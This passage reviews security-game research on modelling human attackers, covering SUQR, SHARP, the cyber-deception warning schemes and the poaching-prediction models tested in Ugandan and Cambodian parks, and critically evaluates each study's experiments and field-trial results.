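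One explanation for MATCH's victory is that the researchers had adjusted the wrong part of the quantal model. λ controls how much people err, but the model still assumes that expected value is what they are trying to maximize. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) replaced expected value with a weighted sum of the numbers on the screen. The model is called SUQR, for subjective utility quantal response. If x_i is the coverage of target i, R_i the follower's reward and P_i the follower's penalty, then

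S_i = w₁·x_i + w₂·R_i + w₃·P_i.

This sum replaces λ·U_i in the formula for quantal response, so the weights take over the role of λ. Nguyen and colleagues estimated the weights from 33 people who each played 10 games, and got w₁ = −9.85, w₂ = 0.37 and w₃ = 0.15. With these values, ten percentage points of extra coverage cut the odds of an attack on a gate by about 63 percent. An extra point of reward raises them by about 45 percent, and a penalty one point worse lowers them by about 14 percent.

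Adding coverage to rewards makes little sense as a calculation of value. The harm from meeting a guard depends on what the attacker stands to lose, so coverage ought to matter more at gates with high stakes, but in SUQR it matters equally at every gate. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that people may use rules of thumb instead of multiplying probabilities by payoffs, and they cite earlier research in which simple weighted sums predicted well.

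SUQR's predicted distribution passed the statistical test in 51 percent of the 100 structures from the MATCH experiment, a large improvement over the 8 percent for quantal response with λ = 0.76. Adding the leader's reward and penalty to SUQR, which also appeared on the screen, reduced its pass rate to 44 percent.

The SUQR weights can also mislead when a plan leaves a gate empty. In the game where 21 percent of subjects took the certain point at gate 8, ordinary quantal response predicted 7 percent, while the SUQR weights imply about 60 percent. Overestimating may be the safer error for a leader, because a model that exaggerates the appeal of empty gates leads to plans that keep some coverage on gates where a theft would cause a large loss.

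### The rematches against MATCH

Nguyen and colleagues then computed plans against SUQR and compared them with MATCH and other methods. 547 people played 11,102 games. The researchers used 22 payoff structures for the eight-gate game, with the two sides' interests ranging from directly opposed to unrelated. They again chose structures for which the methods gave different plans. The table shows the number of statistically significant wins, including those from the earlier contests between MATCH and ordinary quantal response.

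| Response model | Opponent and setting | Model's plan won | No significant difference | Opponent won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal response, λ = 0.75 | MATCH, 100 structures | 6 | 52 | 42 |
| Quantal response, λ refitted | MATCH, 15 structures it had won | 0 | 7 | 8 |
| SUQR | MATCH, online workers | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| SUQR | Improved MATCH, online workers | 5 | 14 | 3 |
| SUQR | MATCH, intelligence experts | 6 | 13 | 3 |
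| SUQR | MATCH, 24 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| SUQR, weights refitted | MATCH, 24 targets | 11 | 10 | 1 |

MATCH lost only 5 to 3 after the researchers improved it in two ways, which complicates reading the record of 13 wins to 1 as a victory for response models over robust methods. The researchers measured the follower's loss with SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected value, and they chose β by testing 100 values against simulated SUQR followers. With either change alone, MATCH lost 8 to 2.

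Most of SUQR's advantage therefore seems to come from a better description of what followers want, which a robust method can use too. The improved MATCH is a hybrid, since it takes its measure of the follower's loss and its β from a fitted response model. Nguyen and colleagues still prefer the SUQR plan because it won slightly more often (5 wins to 3, with 14 draws) and because searching for β takes a lot of computation in large games. The earnings results alone don't establish which plan is better.

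#### Intelligence experts

Critics often object that the subjects in all these experiments were students or online workers. To address this, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 27 current and former members of what they call the best unit of the Israeli Intelligence Corps. These experts played the same 22 structures against plans based on the online workers' weights.

Fitting ordinary quantal response to the experts' choices gave λ = 0.91, compared with 0.77 for the online workers. The experts also earned a higher expected value in 34 of 44 games. They were thus more careful than the workers but still far from perfect best response. At λ = 0.91, a person is about 40 percent as likely to choose a gate worth one point less as to choose the better gate. The SUQR plan earned more against the experts than the DOBSS plan in all 22 structures, and significantly more in 19.

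This is the best laboratory evidence against the argument that professionals would behave as DOBSS assumes. The experts had security training, a clear display of the coverage and a small problem, but they were not attackers.

SUQR's lead over MATCH shrank to 6 wins against 3 with the experts, and its plan had the higher average in only half of the structures. Refitting SUQR to the experts' choices gave weights of −11.0, 0.54 and 0.35, all larger in magnitude than the workers' weights, so the experts responded more strongly to each number on the screen, especially the penalty. The researchers had too little access to the experts to test a plan built on these weights.

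#### More targets and new weights

They could run that test on a larger game, with 24 targets and 9 guards, because online workers were easy to recruit. With the weights from the eight-gate game, the SUQR plan beat MATCH 8 to 3. The researchers then refitted the weights to 388 choices from the larger game and got −15.29, 0.53 and 0.34, and the new plan won 11 to 1.

Refitting helped here, though it had not fixed ordinary quantal response in the earlier rematches. The comparison is somewhat uneven because MATCH received no new information about the larger game. Still, it suggests that a leader who can collect a few hundred relevant responses can benefit from a response model if the model has roughly the right form.

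The form of the response model may depend on the setting. *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games* (De Nittis and Trovò, 2018) describes later experiments with repeated games in which the fitted weight on coverage was positive. A positive weight implies that guards attracted attackers, but the subjects were choosing targets with moderate or low coverage.

### Whether better predictions make better plans

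SUQR predicted choices better than quantal response, and plans based on it earned more. Researchers had often assumed that more accurate models produce better plans, and chose among response models by accuracy alone. *Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) provides theoretical support for this assumption by deriving how much data a leader needs to learn a response model, and guarantees for the payoff of a plan based on that model. But such guarantees apply to models that are accurate enough overall, so they don't imply that the more accurate of two flawed models will yield the better plan.

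*Beware the Soothsayer* (Ford, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) tested the assumption that models with smaller prediction errors produce plans that earn more. For each game, the researchers calculated the correlation between the models' prediction errors and the earnings of the plans built on those models. They defined "predictive reliability" as the share of correlations that were strong and in the expected direction (below −0.70). In the 24-target game data, it was 91 percent when they scored each model by its largest error and 85 percent when they used its average error.

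The researchers then ran an experiment in which the attacker travels through a network. Each subject chose a path from a starting point to one of three destinations, worth 3, 5 or 8 points, while the defender placed guards on the network's connections. A subject who met a guard got nothing. The analysis included 394 people, each of whom played 15 networks against plans from one method. The response models were quantal response, SUQR, and versions of SUQR that also included features such as path length. This time, predictive reliability was only 22 to 24 percent.

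The drop from 91 to 23 percent overstates the contrast. The 24-target analysis compared only two models, so every correlation was either −1 or +1, and chance alone would have given 50 percent. The network analysis compared more models, and a strong correlation among several noisy results is much less likely to arise by chance. Even so, choosing a model for the network game by its accuracy would have given little assurance of a plan that earned more.

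A shortage of data does not seem to explain the result, because most models' errors had leveled off by about 33 subjects. The variety of the data mattered more. Ford and colleagues trained some models on responses to a maximin plan and others on responses to a SUQR-based plan, with about the same number of subjects for each. The models trained on responses to the SUQR-based plan had twice the predictive reliability.

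They attribute this to maximin plans making many paths equivalent. In 11 of the 15 networks, the maximin plan left subjects with only three distinct combinations of reward and risk, one for each destination. Across all the networks, subjects had 50 distinct options under the maximin plan and 86 under the SUQR plan. If coverage hardly varies among paths with the same reward, researchers can learn little from subjects' choices about how much coverage matters. A cautious plan can therefore protect the leader now but produce poor data for the next plan. The two training sets also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not prove that variety alone doubled the reliability.

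### Training a model for the leader's payoff

If accuracy is an unreliable guide, a leader could instead fit the response model to improve the resulting plan. Perrault, Wilder and colleagues (2019) do this in *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games*, which begins with an example of why it might help. One guard protects three targets that matter equally to the defender. The attacker values them at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and a failed attack is worth zero to both sides. The optimal coverage is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

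A defender who estimates the attacker's values as 0.5, 0.5 and 0 finds exactly this plan, despite underestimating the third target by 100 percent. A defender whose estimates are nearly right but slightly too high for the third target moves some coverage there and gets a slightly worse plan. The example also depends on a tie, since all three targets are worth 0.2 to the attacker under the optimal coverage. An attack on the unguarded third target would harm the defender twice as much as an attack on either of the others.

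The usual method fits a response model to past attacks, then optimizes the coverage against it. Perrault and colleagues combine the two steps. Their program repeatedly computes the best coverage against the current model, estimates the defender's utility from that coverage in the training games, and adjusts the model in the direction that would raise that utility.

Estimating the earnings is difficult because people responded only to the coverage they faced. Because SUQR is additive, the program can take the observed frequency of attacks on each target, remove the estimated effect of the old coverage, and add the effect of the new coverage. This works only if people make inferior choices often enough to reveal how they rank all the targets, since someone who always chose the best target would reveal only that one preference.

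On the human choice data from Nguyen and colleagues, the joint method's error in predicting attacks was 2 to 20 percent higher than the two-stage method's, by a standard measure. Yet its plans had a higher estimated value for the defender in most comparisons, by up to 33 percent with 8 targets and 66 percent with 24. The difference was statistically significant for 24 targets and borderline for 8. With 8 targets and fewer than 10 training games, the two-stage method did better. In simulations, where attackers followed SUQR exactly, the joint method's advantage shrank as data became plentiful.

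In further simulations, the joint method's errors were smaller at targets that contributed a lot to the defender's payoff and larger at the others. The experiment by Yang and colleagues shows why that could help. The defender lost 1 point for a theft at gate 8 and 6 points for a theft at gate 6. A model that misses 10 percent of attacks gets the same accuracy penalty at either gate, but training on the defender's payoff makes the error at gate 6 count for more.

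Perrault and colleagues calculated the value of their new plans without testing them on people. They used the old choices and had SUQR predict how people would have reacted to different coverage. If that prediction is wrong, the training and the evaluation contain the same error, and a plan that exploits it would look better than it is.

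## Experiments in which followers learn or receive warnings

When Yang and colleagues tested their plans online, subjects learned only at the end which choices had succeeded, so the result of one attack could not influence the next. Real poachers and thieves soon find out whether an attempt worked, and can try again. Later experiments let subjects react to their successes, to patrols they met, and to warnings from the defender.

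### A poaching game in five rounds

In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people on Mechanical Turk play poachers who set one snare per round in a park of 25 cells. Nine rangers guarded one cell each. For any cell, subjects could see the coverage probability, their penalty if caught, and their reward, which was the number of animals there minus a deduction for distance. If a snare succeeded, the defender lost the number of animals in that cell, with no deduction for distance.

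The same people played five rounds over an average of 2.3 weeks. Each response model had its own group of subjects. There were no data before the first round, so every group began with the maximin plan. After each round, the researchers refitted the group's model to the choices so far and used it to compute a new plan. Each group started with 42 to 49 people, and an average of 38 finished, helped by repeated reminders and a $2.50 bonus for completing all five rounds. Average pay was $7.60.

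Subjects took the result of the previous round into account, although a best responder would ignore it because the screen shows the new coverage and the program draws new positions for the rangers. Averaged over four models and two layouts of the park, 75 percent of those who had succeeded chose a similar cell in the next round, compared with 52 percent of those who had failed. Cells were counted as similar based on their coverage, animals, penalty and distance, not their place on the map.

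Some of that gap may come from differences between subjects. Those who preferred lightly guarded cells succeeded more often, and they may also have been more consistent in their choices. Comparing subjects who faced the same coverage but had different luck would separate the two explanations.

#### What the first round could not teach

Kar and colleagues fitted SUQR, the weighted-sum model from the previous section, to the first-round choices and got a positive weight on coverage, as if rangers attracted poachers. They proved that a defender who believed this should use a pure strategy, always sending rangers to the same cells and leaving every other cell permanently unprotected.

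Their explanation is that people misjudge probabilities, so they replaced the coverage x in SUQR with

f(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ),

where δ and γ are fitted to the data. The weight on coverage then became negative, as one would expect. The fitted curves were S-shaped, which means that people gave too little weight to low and medium probabilities and too much to high ones. With one set of fitted values (δ = 1.2, γ = 1.6), a 5 percent chance of meeting a ranger counts as about 1 percent and a 70 percent chance as about 82 percent. Standard prospect theory assumes the opposite.

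The maximin plan may also explain the positive weight. In a workshop version of the study, *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) note that the defender's reward for catching a poacher was the same in every cell. Maximin coverage then depends only on the number of animals and rises with it. In the first round, subjects therefore never saw a cell with many animals and few rangers, or one with few animals and many rangers, so a fitted model has little basis for separating the appeal of animals from the fear of rangers. The same fits show a typical symptom of this problem, a slightly negative weight on reward, which would mean that poachers disliked animals.

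Kar and colleagues make a similar point about early data in general. A leader learns only about the kinds of target that its past policies have shown to followers, and collecting more responses to the same policy does not fill the gaps. The optimizer then computes a plan containing combinations of coverage and animals that no follower has faced, and the model's predictions for those combinations are mostly guesswork.

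#### SHARP

SHARP (Stochastic Human behavior model with AttRactiveness and Probability weighting) adds past results to SUQR. For each type of cell, it takes the successes minus the failures in a round and divides by the number of attacks, which gives a score between −1 and 1. The average score over the rounds so far is the cell type's attractiveness, A. A cell's value to the poacher is then

S = (1 − dA)·w₁·f(x) + (1 + dA)·w₂·(animals) + (1 + dA)·w₃·(penalty) + (1 − dA)·w₄·(distance).

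The weights on coverage and distance are negative, so past success makes both count for less, while the animals count for more. The factor d limits the adjustment when there is little data, rising from 1/4 after the first round to 1 after the fourth. In an example from Kar and colleagues, every first-round attack on cells with two animals and 25 percent coverage succeeded. The adjustment raises the value of such a cell from −0.29 to 0.86, which roughly triples the odds of an attack there.

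SHARP scores a type of cell that subjects have not yet seen by taking a weighted average of the scores of the five most similar types they have seen. This may be what protects the defender early on. If a plan leaves a cell with animals unguarded, the most similar known cells are lightly guarded ones, where most attacks succeeded. SHARP therefore predicts more attacks on the unguarded cell, which makes the optimizer more likely to send a ranger there.

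SHARP pools the results of the whole group, although each subject knew only their own and had no way to share them. Poachers from the same village might share what they learn. If they do, pooled scores could describe them better than they describe these subjects, but the experiment cannot test that.

#### Round by round

The contest included maximin, SHARP and three versions of SUQR, all with the new probability curve. The first version of SUQR fits one set of weights to everyone. The Bayesian version fits separate weights to each attack. The robust version protects against the fitted set of weights that would be worst for the defender. Kar and colleagues did not test MATCH, the strongest robust method in the one-shot contests.

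In round 2, the first round in which the fitted models affected the patrols, all three versions of SUQR did significantly worse than maximin. On the second layout, the defender earned −5.26 with the plain version, −0.18 with maximin and −0.10 with SHARP. The average cell held fewer than four animals, so subjects must have found cells with few rangers and many more animals than average.

The plain version then improved. On the first layout it beat maximin in rounds 3, 4 and 5, but needed all five rounds to make up for its early loss. On the second layout it clearly beat maximin only in round 5, and its total never caught up. The robust version beat maximin in rounds 4 and 5 on the first layout, too late to recover its losses. The Bayesian version did worst throughout, although the original version of PAWS, a system for planning ranger patrols, relied on it.

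SHARP significantly outperformed all the other methods in every round after the first. In round 2 of the second layout, its lead over maximin was only 0.08 points, so its main benefit at that stage was avoiding the other models' losses. Applying the full adjustment from the start (d = 1) still beat plain SUQR on the first layout but did worse than the cautious version.

The researchers designed SHARP after seeing how subjects responded to other models on the first two layouts, which gave SHARP an advantage on those layouts. It also did best on two further layouts with randomly scattered animals. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016) extends the study and reports that SHARP also did best against wildlife security experts at a national park in Indonesia. A reinforcement-learning model, which also adjusts to past results, did worse than SHARP. The experts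 know far more about poaching than online workers do, but they work to prevent poaching and are not poachers themselves.

Kar and colleagues attribute plain SUQR's later improvement to the variety of the plans in rounds 3 to 5, which exposed subjects to many more levels of coverage. The number of choices grew at the same time, so this experiment alone cannot show which mattered more. In the network experiment by Ford and colleagues, a more varied plan produced more useful data from about the same number of people, which supports the explanation based on variety.

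Collecting varied data can do lasting harm outside the laboratory, because a round in a park can last for months and animals may be killed during a bad one. Kar and colleagues add that rangers may stop trusting the system after heavy losses, and that changes in the park may force the defender to start learning again. Five rounds are also too few to show whether poachers would eventually adapt to SHARP. The subjects had no reason to mislead the researchers about their preferences, but followers who expect to face the defender for longer might.

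### Thieves who move from station to station

A pickpocket on a train network moves around and goes elsewhere on seeing a police officer, rather than choosing one target from a distance. *Human Adversaries in Opportunistic Crime Security Games*, by Abbasi, Short and colleagues, simulated this with a treasure hunt on a metro map with six stations. Each station held between 2 and 10 stars, and two officers patrolled three stations each. The subjects could see how much time the officers spent at each station on average, but not the rule by which they moved. They saw an officer only when they arrived at the same station.

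Players earned a station's stars if they arrived when no officer was present. If they met an officer, they earned nothing but were not penalized. Travel used up a limited supply of time, and after each visit the game had a 10 percent chance of ending. The analysis covered 167 people, who each played four maps for $1 plus a cent per star.

Subjects were more willing to travel just after meeting an officer, which makes sense if the officer might still be there. The researchers fitted one set of SUQR weights to moves made after meeting an officer and another to all other moves. Each extra unit of distance cut the odds of choosing a station by about 35 percent in the first set and about 53 percent in the second.

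Subjects seem to have made less use of the meeting to predict where the officer would be next. Models based on the officers' long-run average positions predicted subjects' moves better than models that projected the officers' positions from the latest sighting. However, subjects did not know the patrol rule, so they could not have made that projection accurately.

Ordinary quantal response, with a fitted λ of 0.36, predicted less accurately than every version of SUQR. The best model added an S-shaped probability curve and measured each station's stars relative to those at the current station. Its errors still amounted to assigning about a third of the moves to the wrong station, compared with about 43 percent for perfect rationality. Sampling noise accounts for some of the error.

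This experiment and the poaching game both produced S-shaped curves, but the curves differ. A coverage of 30 percent counts as about 24 percent with the values from the poaching game above and about 47 percent with one set of values from the treasure hunt. The same patrol would seem weaker than it is to the first group and stronger than it is to the second. The difference may come from the stakes, the display or the rest of the fitted model, so a defender could not safely use either curve in a new setting.

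Abbasi and colleagues compared the models by their predictions and did not test new patrols computed from them. The results therefore give no estimate of how much an officer would gain from using the better model. They also imposed no penalty on participants, which makes the results less informative about theft, where the chance of arrest is the main reason to avoid the police.

### A rational attacker would obey these warnings

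Defenders can also influence an attacker after the attacker has chosen a target. A sign announcing a speed check slows drivers even on days when there is no check, as long as the sign is true often enough. In 2015, Haifeng Xu and colleagues worked out how often a defender can bluff this way. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception* (Cranford, Tambe and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme and a game for testing it on people.

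In the game, subjects play employees who try to steal data from their company. Two security analysts monitor six computers, and the screen shows each computer's reward, penalty and coverage probability. The subject picks a computer and may then see a warning that an analyst is monitoring it. The subject can attack anyway or withdraw for zero points. Subjects play four rounds of 25 attempts, with new payoffs in each round.

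The defender commits to a warning policy as well as to coverage. Under Xu and colleagues' scheme, a monitored computer always produces a warning, and an unmonitored one produces a false warning just often enough to make an attack after a warning worth zero on average. If x is the coverage, the overall chance of a false warning is

x · |penalty| / reward.

One computer in the second round has a reward of 8, a penalty of −5 and coverage of 0.48. The chance of a false warning is 0.48 × 5/8, or 0.30, so the subject sees a warning 78 percent of the time, and about 62 percent of those warnings are true. Attacking after a warning earns 0.62 × (−5) + 0.38 × 8, which is zero on average. If the subject withdraws after every warning, 22 percent of attempts succeed. Without warnings, an attacker who always went ahead would succeed 52 percent of the time.

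#### Another tie

After a warning, attacking and withdrawing are worth exactly the same, so the scheme's prediction depends on the same tie-breaking convention as the DOBSS plan does. Attacking after a warning is therefore not evidence of irrationality, even when subjects know how often the warnings are false.

*Warning Time* (Cooney, Vayanos and colleagues, 2019) reports that subjects frequently ignored the warnings. In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues collected 17,786 decisions made after a warning, under three schemes. Given how often warnings appeared, that many decisions would take roughly 220 to 300 people. In the second round, subjects attacked after 72 percent of warnings, though the theory predicts they never would. When there was no warning, they attacked more than 96 percent of the time, as the theory predicts.

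Cranford and colleagues also built a computer model of the attacker that bases each choice on the results of similar past situations. The model accurately reproduced people's decisions. Such a model can explain why experience changes behavior even when the screen already shows the relevant probabilities.

#### Warning less often

Cooney and colleagues suspected that people were seeing too many warnings. In the second-round data, subjects attacked after 83 percent of warnings on computers that showed warnings at least 77 percent of the time, and after 61 percent on computers that showed them less than 62 percent of the time. Frequency may not fully explain this difference, because computers with frequent warnings also had different payoffs, and one of the three schemes had changed the share of false warnings.

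Their redesign cuts true and false warnings by the same proportion, so a warning remains as believable as before. An analyst now sometimes monitors a computer without any warning, so the attacker can no longer be sure that it is safe to attack when no warning appears. The table shows the computer from the example with a quarter fewer warnings. The last row uses the attack rates from the researchers' fitted model for computers like this one, and assumes an attack whenever there is no warning.

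| Share of attempts | No warnings | Xu and colleagues' scheme | A quarter fewer warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored, with warning | 0% | 48% | 36% |
| Unmonitored, with warning | 0% | 30% | 22.5% |
| Monitored, no warning | 48% | 0% | 12% |
| Unmonitored, no warning | 52% | 22% | 29.5% |
| Successful thefts if subjects obey every warning | 52% | 22% | 29.5% |
| Successful thefts at fitted attack rates | 52% | 47% | 44% |

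Cooney and colleagues prove in general that the redesign is worse for the defender against attackers who obey every warning. Against people it is slightly better here, because the gain in compliance outweighs the effect of bluffing less often. Cutting warnings by a quarter helps the defender only if the share of warnings that people obey rises by more than a third.

That balance differs between computers, so the researchers trained a decision tree and a neural network to predict attacks after a warning, and computed a separate frequency for each computer. The plan based on the neural network kept nearly all the warnings on a computer with a reward of 5 and a penalty of −3, but only about half on one with a reward of 8 and a penalty of −9.

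They then tested the plans on people. Over all four rounds, every warning scheme in the main comparison earned the defender significantly more than no warnings, and all three schemes with reduced warnings beat the original one (p < 0.01). The two learned schemes did best. An earlier attempt that adjusted only the share of false warnings produced more warnings overall, more attacks and a worse result than the original scheme.

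In the main comparison, the defender's average total was between −70 and −40 points under every plan. Under the same scoring rule, if subjects spread their choices evenly, the defender would lose about 67 points if they always attacked and about 25 if they obeyed every warning in the original scheme. The redesign therefore recovered only part of the gain the theory predicted.

The scoring rule also overstates the benefit of warnings. It calculates the defender's loss from each attack using the computer's overall coverage, even though an analyst is more likely to be watching after a warning. In the example, a subject who withdraws after a warning reduces the defender's loss by 0.38 points on average, but the rule counts this as 0.52. This probably matters little when comparing the original scheme with the reduced ones, since all have the same proportion of false warnings, but it exaggerates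 their advantage over no warnings.

None of the three successful redesigns removes the tie. A defender could remove it by sending fewer false warnings while keeping all the true ones. In the example, if false warnings fell from 30 to 24 percent of attempts, a subject who attacked after a warning would lose about 0.7 points on average. The defender would bluff less often, but attackers would have a real reason to withdraw. We don't know whether people would respond to such a small loss, but testing this would help show how much of the disobedience comes from the tie and how much from people's dislike of giving up.

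Subjects became more obedient to warnings with experience, and the learned schemes took advantage of this. The neural network's plan showed fewer warnings than the original scheme in the first three rounds and about as many in the fourth, when it still earned significantly more. *Adaptive Cyber Deception* extends the idea with a scheme that adjusts to each attacker. But the four-round experiment ended just after the defender had raised the number of warnings again. In a fifth and sixth round, subjects might have gone back to ignoring them, and attackers who could talk to each other might have discovered the bluffs sooner.

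## Field data and field trials: poachers, fare evaders and drivers

Poachers, fare evaders and drunk drivers break the law often enough for researchers to see how they respond to patrols, which is not possible with terrorists at an airport. De Nittis and Trovò note that poachers strike repeatedly and usually do little surveillance before each attempt. Poachers are therefore less likely than the attacker in a standard security game to know the coverage probabilities, but they leave far more data. Most of those data come from patrols, so they contain only what rangers or police found.

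### What ranger records contain

PAWS (Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security) predicts where rangers will find signs of poaching and uses the predictions to plan patrol routes. The predictions rely on data from patrols, during which rangers carry GPS devices and note the animals, people, campsites, snares, cartridges and carcasses they see. *Stay Ahead of Poachers* (Xu, Gholami and colleagues, 2019) uses data from two national parks in Uganda, Murchison Falls and Queen Elizabeth, and from Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. It divides each park into squares one kilometer wide and each year into three-month periods. Each record gives the distance that rangers covered in one square during one period and whether they found signs of poaching there. They found signs in 14.3 percent of the records from Murchison Falls, 4.7 percent of those from Queen Elizabeth and 0.36 percent of those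 from Srepok (155 of 43,269).

A snare is proof that a poacher was there, but finding none is only weak evidence that no poacher came, because rangers can easily miss snares. Poachers hide them in dense grass, and rangers walk only a few paths through each square. In Srepok, rangers travel by motorbike, which makes snares even easier to miss. In all three parks, the share of squares with finds rises with the distance patrolled.

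Places can look safe only because rangers rarely visit them. Suppose poachers set snares in a fifth of the squares on a park map, whether or not the squares are well patrolled. Rangers detect the poaching in half of the affected squares that they patrol well, but in only one in twenty of the others. They will record poaching in 10 percent of all well-patrolled squares and 1 percent of the rest. A model fitted to these records without correcting for missed snares would predict that poachers prefer to work near rangers, and patrols planned with it would return to the places rangers already visit.

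### Two layers: attack and detection

Nguyen, Sinha and colleagues (2016), in *CAPTURE*, deal with missed snares by modeling attacks and detection separately. The chance that poachers attack a square is

e^z / (1 + e^z),

where z is a weighted sum of the ranger coverage, whether poachers attacked the square in the previous period, and features such as animal density, slope and distance to roads. The chance that rangers find something is then

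(chance of attack) · (coverage) · (chance that rangers who are present detect the signs),

and the last factor depends on the terrain. SUQR, the laboratory model that PAWS used at the time, divides a known number of attacks among the targets. CAPTURE gives each square its own probability, so its users do not have to know how many poachers there are.

Most attacks go unobserved, so the fitting program alternates between two steps. It uses the current weights to estimate how likely an attack was in each square, including squares where rangers found nothing, then adjusts the weights to fit those estimates.

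Nguyen and colleagues tested CAPTURE on twelve years of records from Queen Elizabeth, repeatedly training it on four years and predicting the fifth. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen square with poaching above a randomly chosen square without it, so guessing scores 0.5. CAPTURE scored about 0.75 for the poaching of elephants, buffalo and hippos and 0.74 for other animals, while SUQR scored about 0.57 for both. CAPTURE still scored 0.71 without its memory of past attacks, so most of its gain over SUQR came from other differences. These could include the detection layer or the richer description of the terrain, since SUQR normally uses only three or four features.

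With two layers, different combinations of attack and detection rates can also explain the same finds equally well. If rangers find snares in 10 percent of their visits to some type of square, poachers may be attacking it 20 percent of the time with half of the attacks detected, or all the time with a tenth detected. The two explanations would call for very different patrols. *Cloudy with a Chance of Poaching* reports that CAPTURE sometimes predicted near-certain attacks on 80 percent of the park. Its predictions of what rangers would find could still be reasonable, because low estimated detection rates offset the exaggerated attack rates.

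### Decision trees against the game-based models

Kar and colleagues first tried to repair CAPTURE. They simplified its detection layer, replaced current coverage with coverage in the previous period, and penalized squares that are hard to reach. None of these changes worked, so they turned to decision trees, which classify squares with a series of yes-or-no questions about their features.

The INTERCEPT system takes a majority vote of five decision trees. Two of the trees also account for whether a square lies next to several others with predicted attacks, because poaching tends to cluster. Another two are penalized less for false alarms during training, which makes sense because an apparent false alarm may be a snare that rangers missed.

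The table compares INTERCEPT with CAPTURE on two years of records held out from training. The score in the last column is the share of attacked squares that a model flags, multiplied by itself and then divided by the share of all squares that it flags. A model that flags the whole park scores 1.

| Test year and model | Flagged squares with recorded attacks | Attacked squares flagged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
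| 2014, CAPTURE | 25% | 39% | 3.5 |
| 2014, CAPTURE with previous coverage | 8% | 48% | 1.3 |
| 2014, INTERCEPT | 37% | 45% | 5.8 |
| 2015, CAPTURE | 13% | 63% | 1.1 |
| 2015, CAPTURE with previous coverage | 11% | 57% | 0.9 |
| 2015, INTERCEPT | 63% | 41% | 3.5 |

The 2015 scores imply that CAPTURE flagged about 37 percent of the park and INTERCEPT about 5 percent. A park with few rangers can act on INTERCEPT's forecast but hardly on CAPTURE's. The version of CAPTURE that uses previous patrol coverage is more realistic for forecasting, since poachers may not know the current patrols. In 2015, that version did worse than flagging every square.

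Some of INTERCEPT's lead may come from how the researchers compared the models. They turned CAPTURE's probabilities into yes-or-no predictions by flagging every square at or above the average, and a stricter cutoff would have flagged fewer squares. They also compared ensembles and voting rules on the same test years, which favors whichever combination happened to fit those years. But when the task was to predict what rangers would find, INTERCEPT also scored higher on a measure that covers all cutoffs, by 0.45 to 0.33 in 2014 and 0.49 to 0.29 in 2015.

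The trees were also more practical. CAPTURE took about six hours to run, and its weights were hard for park staff to interpret, whereas a wildlife expert could read five trees and judge whether their rules made sense. Kar and colleagues conclude that complex behavioral models can backfire when data are sparse and noisy.

This result does not settle which kind of model should guide patrols. A tree can learn where poachers went under past patrols without learning how they would react to different ones, which a leader who wants to change the policy needs to know. Ford and colleagues had already found in the laboratory that a more accurate model does not reliably produce a better plan.

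### Sending rangers to the predicted places

To test INTERCEPT in the field, Kar and colleagues chose two areas of Queen Elizabeth, each about 9 square kilometers, where the model predicted several attacks and rangers had seldom patrolled. In one month the rangers recorded 25 signs of illegal activity, including a poached elephant, a roll of elephant snares and a cache of ten antelope snares. The historical average in and around these areas was 2.28 a month.

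That elevenfold difference is hard to interpret. Nineteen of the 25 findings were signs of trespassing, such as litter and ashes. Without them, the comparison is 6 findings against a historical average of about 2.1. That average also isn't adjusted for how much rangers patrolled, and patrolling a neglected area intensively may turn up more signs whether or not a model chose it. Xu and colleagues call the test inconclusive because it had no control group.

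*Evaluation of Predictive Models for Wildlife Poaching Activity through Controlled Field Test*, by Gholami, Ford and colleagues, describes the next test, which did have a comparison group. For eight months, rangers in Queen Elizabeth patrolled 27 areas, each three kilometers by three and divided into nine squares. The researchers had classified the areas with a newer model, which combined decision trees with a model of how poaching spreads over space and time. It predicted attacks in at least five squares in each of the 5 "high" areas, and in fewer than five in each of the other 22. The researchers didn't tell the rangers which areas were "high", so that expectations would not affect how hard they searched.

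Rangers made 15 snare observations in 130 kilometers of walking in the high areas and 4 in 322 kilometers in the low ones, about nine times as many per kilometer. Only two of the five high areas had any snares, as did three of the 22 low areas. If the labels were unrelated to where snares were, at least two of these five areas with snares would be in the high group about 22 percent of the time by chance. The higher rate in the high areas is what the labels predicted, but most of the difference comes from a single area, which the published mean and standard deviation imply accounted for 12 of the 15 observations.

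Xu and colleagues then ran larger blinded tests at Murchison Falls and Srepok, with three levels of predicted risk. The table shows the number of patrolled squares in which rangers found signs of poaching.

| Test | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murchison Falls, November–December 2017 | 6 of 18 | 5 of 21 | 2 of 10 |
| Murchison Falls, January–March 2018 | 17 of 36 | 7 of 34 | 1 of 13 |
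| Srepok, December 2018–January 2019 | 14 of 42 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 36 |
| Srepok, February–March 2019 | 7 of 22 | 2 of 25 | 0 |

The differences between risk groups are statistically significant for Murchison Falls as a whole (p = 0.01) and for each of the Srepok tests (p = 0.02 and 0.007). But at Murchison Falls the rangers searched the high-risk squares more intensively. In the first test they walked about 4 kilometers in each high-risk square and 1.3 in each low-risk one, and they made more finds per kilometer in the low-risk squares. Xu and colleagues suggest that the rangers knew from experience which areas deserved more attention. Finds per kilometer are not a fair measure either, because a square counts only once however many snares it contains.

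The result from Srepok is clearer. In the first test there, rangers covered similar distances at every risk level, between 2.3 and 2.8 kilometers per square, and found nothing in the low-risk squares. The researchers had also excluded the half of the sanctuary with the most past patrolling, so the model could not succeed just by selecting places where rangers already knew they would find snares.

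### Finding snares and reducing poaching

Predictions that lead rangers to snares are useful because each snare removed may save an animal. In the first month at Srepok, rangers removed more than 1,000 snares, compared with 200 or 300 in a typical month. But the sanctuary had more than twice as many rangers in 2018 as in 2016, and the monthly comparison has no control group. Even a controlled comparison of removals would not show whether poachers had set fewer snares.

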